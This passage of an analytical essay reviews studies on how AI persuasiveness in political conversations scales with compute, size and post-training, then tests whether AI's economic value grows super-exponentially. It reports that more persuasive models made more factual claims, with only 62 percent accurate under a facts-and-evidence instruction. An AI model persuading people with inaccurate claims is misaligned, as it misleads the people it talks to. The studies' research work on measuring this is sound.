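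The team dropped "log scaling law" from the title of the journal version. There, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared several curves by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. A curve that is S-shaped in the logarithm of N had an average error of 1.40, a logarithm 1.47 and a power law 1.51. The data barely separate these curves, but their forecasts differ a great deal:

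| Parameters | Extra persuasion over 300 billion, logarithm | Extra persuasion over 300 billion, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 2.9 points | less than 1 point |
| 30 trillion | 5.8 points | 1.25 points |

There is also reason to expect the curve to flatten. The team checked whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Small models often failed this check, while the largest had perfect scores. After the team adjusted for these scores, the relationship between size and persuasion was no longer statistically significant. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they passed the check more often. A model that already passes every time can't become more persuasive in this way.

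### Conversations

A conversation lets a model answer objections and keep adding evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message written by the same model.

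Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to a model's effect. The estimate was 1.83 points among the open models, which spanned about a 5,000-fold range of compute and which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. A more flexible curve did not predict results significantly better than a straight line against the logarithm of compute. This is some of the best evidence for Barak's rule, because the outcome is a change in people and the open models all had the same conversation training.

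The rule did not hold among models that companies had trained in their own ways, where the estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok 3, which both probably used much more compute.

The March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o of presumably the same size. The difference came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so getting the same improvement from scale would take about 160 times as much compute.

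Post-training can also make a small model as persuasive as a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A rule based on parameter count alone would badly underestimate how persuasive such a system is.

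More persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, and those claims were often less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. But when the newer GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

### Can AI persuade better than experts?

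*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people across earlier studies. Newer models have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations.

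AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

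The team did not estimate an effect per tenfold increase in parameters or compute, so these results change our view of how persuasive AI is but not of how persuasion grows with size. Reply length and speed help explain the AI's advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching.

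The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the effect on opinion rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that relationship is causal, a developer could make a model more persuasive without making it larger, by making it faster or its replies longer, though each further point of opinion change would take more additional claims than the last.

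The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A slope measured immediately after a conversation therefore describes short-term persuasion. Lasting influence also depends on how often people talk to the model and whether they want to discuss politics with it.

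### Does value grow faster than intelligence?

Altman also claims that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Testing this requires measures of both intelligence and value. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, observed that revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Revenue that rises tenfold with every 15 points is growing exponentially. If growth were super-exponential, each further tenfold increase would take fewer points than the last, perhaps 15, then 12, then 9. The observation therefore supports a weaker version of Altman's claim. Even that version depends on how the index spaces its points, which rests on an assumed link between capability and test scores.

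Relating revenue to compute avoids this dependence. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by about 24 points on the index and 1.05 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, so one unit corresponds to about 23 points. The table combines this conversion with the slopes for Meta's models. The last row uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that doubling compute has the same effect.

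| Basis for the estimate | Index points from 10 × compute | Revenue from 10 × compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.3 | × 2.6 | 0.42 |
| Average of Meta's families | 8.8 | × 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 | 10.5 | × 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 points per doubling | 15 | × 10 | 1.0 |

If these relationships hold, revenue follows a power law in compute, not a logarithm. But for most of the table the exponent is below 1, so revenue grows more slowly than compute. At the average slope, using 100 times more compute would bring in only about 15 times more revenue. Altman's argument for exponentially increasing investment would then also depend on cheaper chips or better algorithms.

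The calculation assumes that a higher index causes higher revenue, but the fact that both have risen steadily doesn't establish this. At the index's recent pace, a tenfold increase in revenue per 15 points is almost the same as a tenfold increase every 13 months. Most of the data also comes from after ChatGPT's launch, which is too short a period to show whether the rate will last.

Revenue is price multiplied by the amount sold, and both can change while a model stays the same. A company that signs up twice as many customers at the same price doubles its revenue without improving its model. If a rival then offers an equally good model for half the price, the first company may have to match that price and lose the gain. In 2024, Merali cited a report from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of a given level of performance had recently been falling tenfold each year. At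 that rate, customers would have to buy ten times as much AI of the same quality each year to keep revenue level.

Revenue can also exclude most of the value. In the translation experiment, AI saved about 72 hours of work across nearly 1,400 tasks. At the translators' average earnings of $1.18 a minute, that time was worth about $5,100, but running the models cost less than a dollar. If a company had charged only what the models cost to run, nearly all the benefit would have gone to the translators and their clients, and almost none would have appeared as revenue.

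Productivity estimates are a more direct attempt to measure this benefit. Merali used the experiment with consultants, analysts and managers to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent), labour's share of costs (57 percent) and an average gain of 175 percent on those tasks. The 175 percent figure starts from the 81 percent gain in earnings per minute and adds five years of the 8 percent yearly trend. Starting from a 50 percent gain instead would lower the estimate to about 14 percent, and the yearly trend is doubtful because it includes people with no AI. These estimates measure value better than revenue does, but they depend on an assumed growth rate for the next decade, so they can't be used to test whether value grows super-exponentially.
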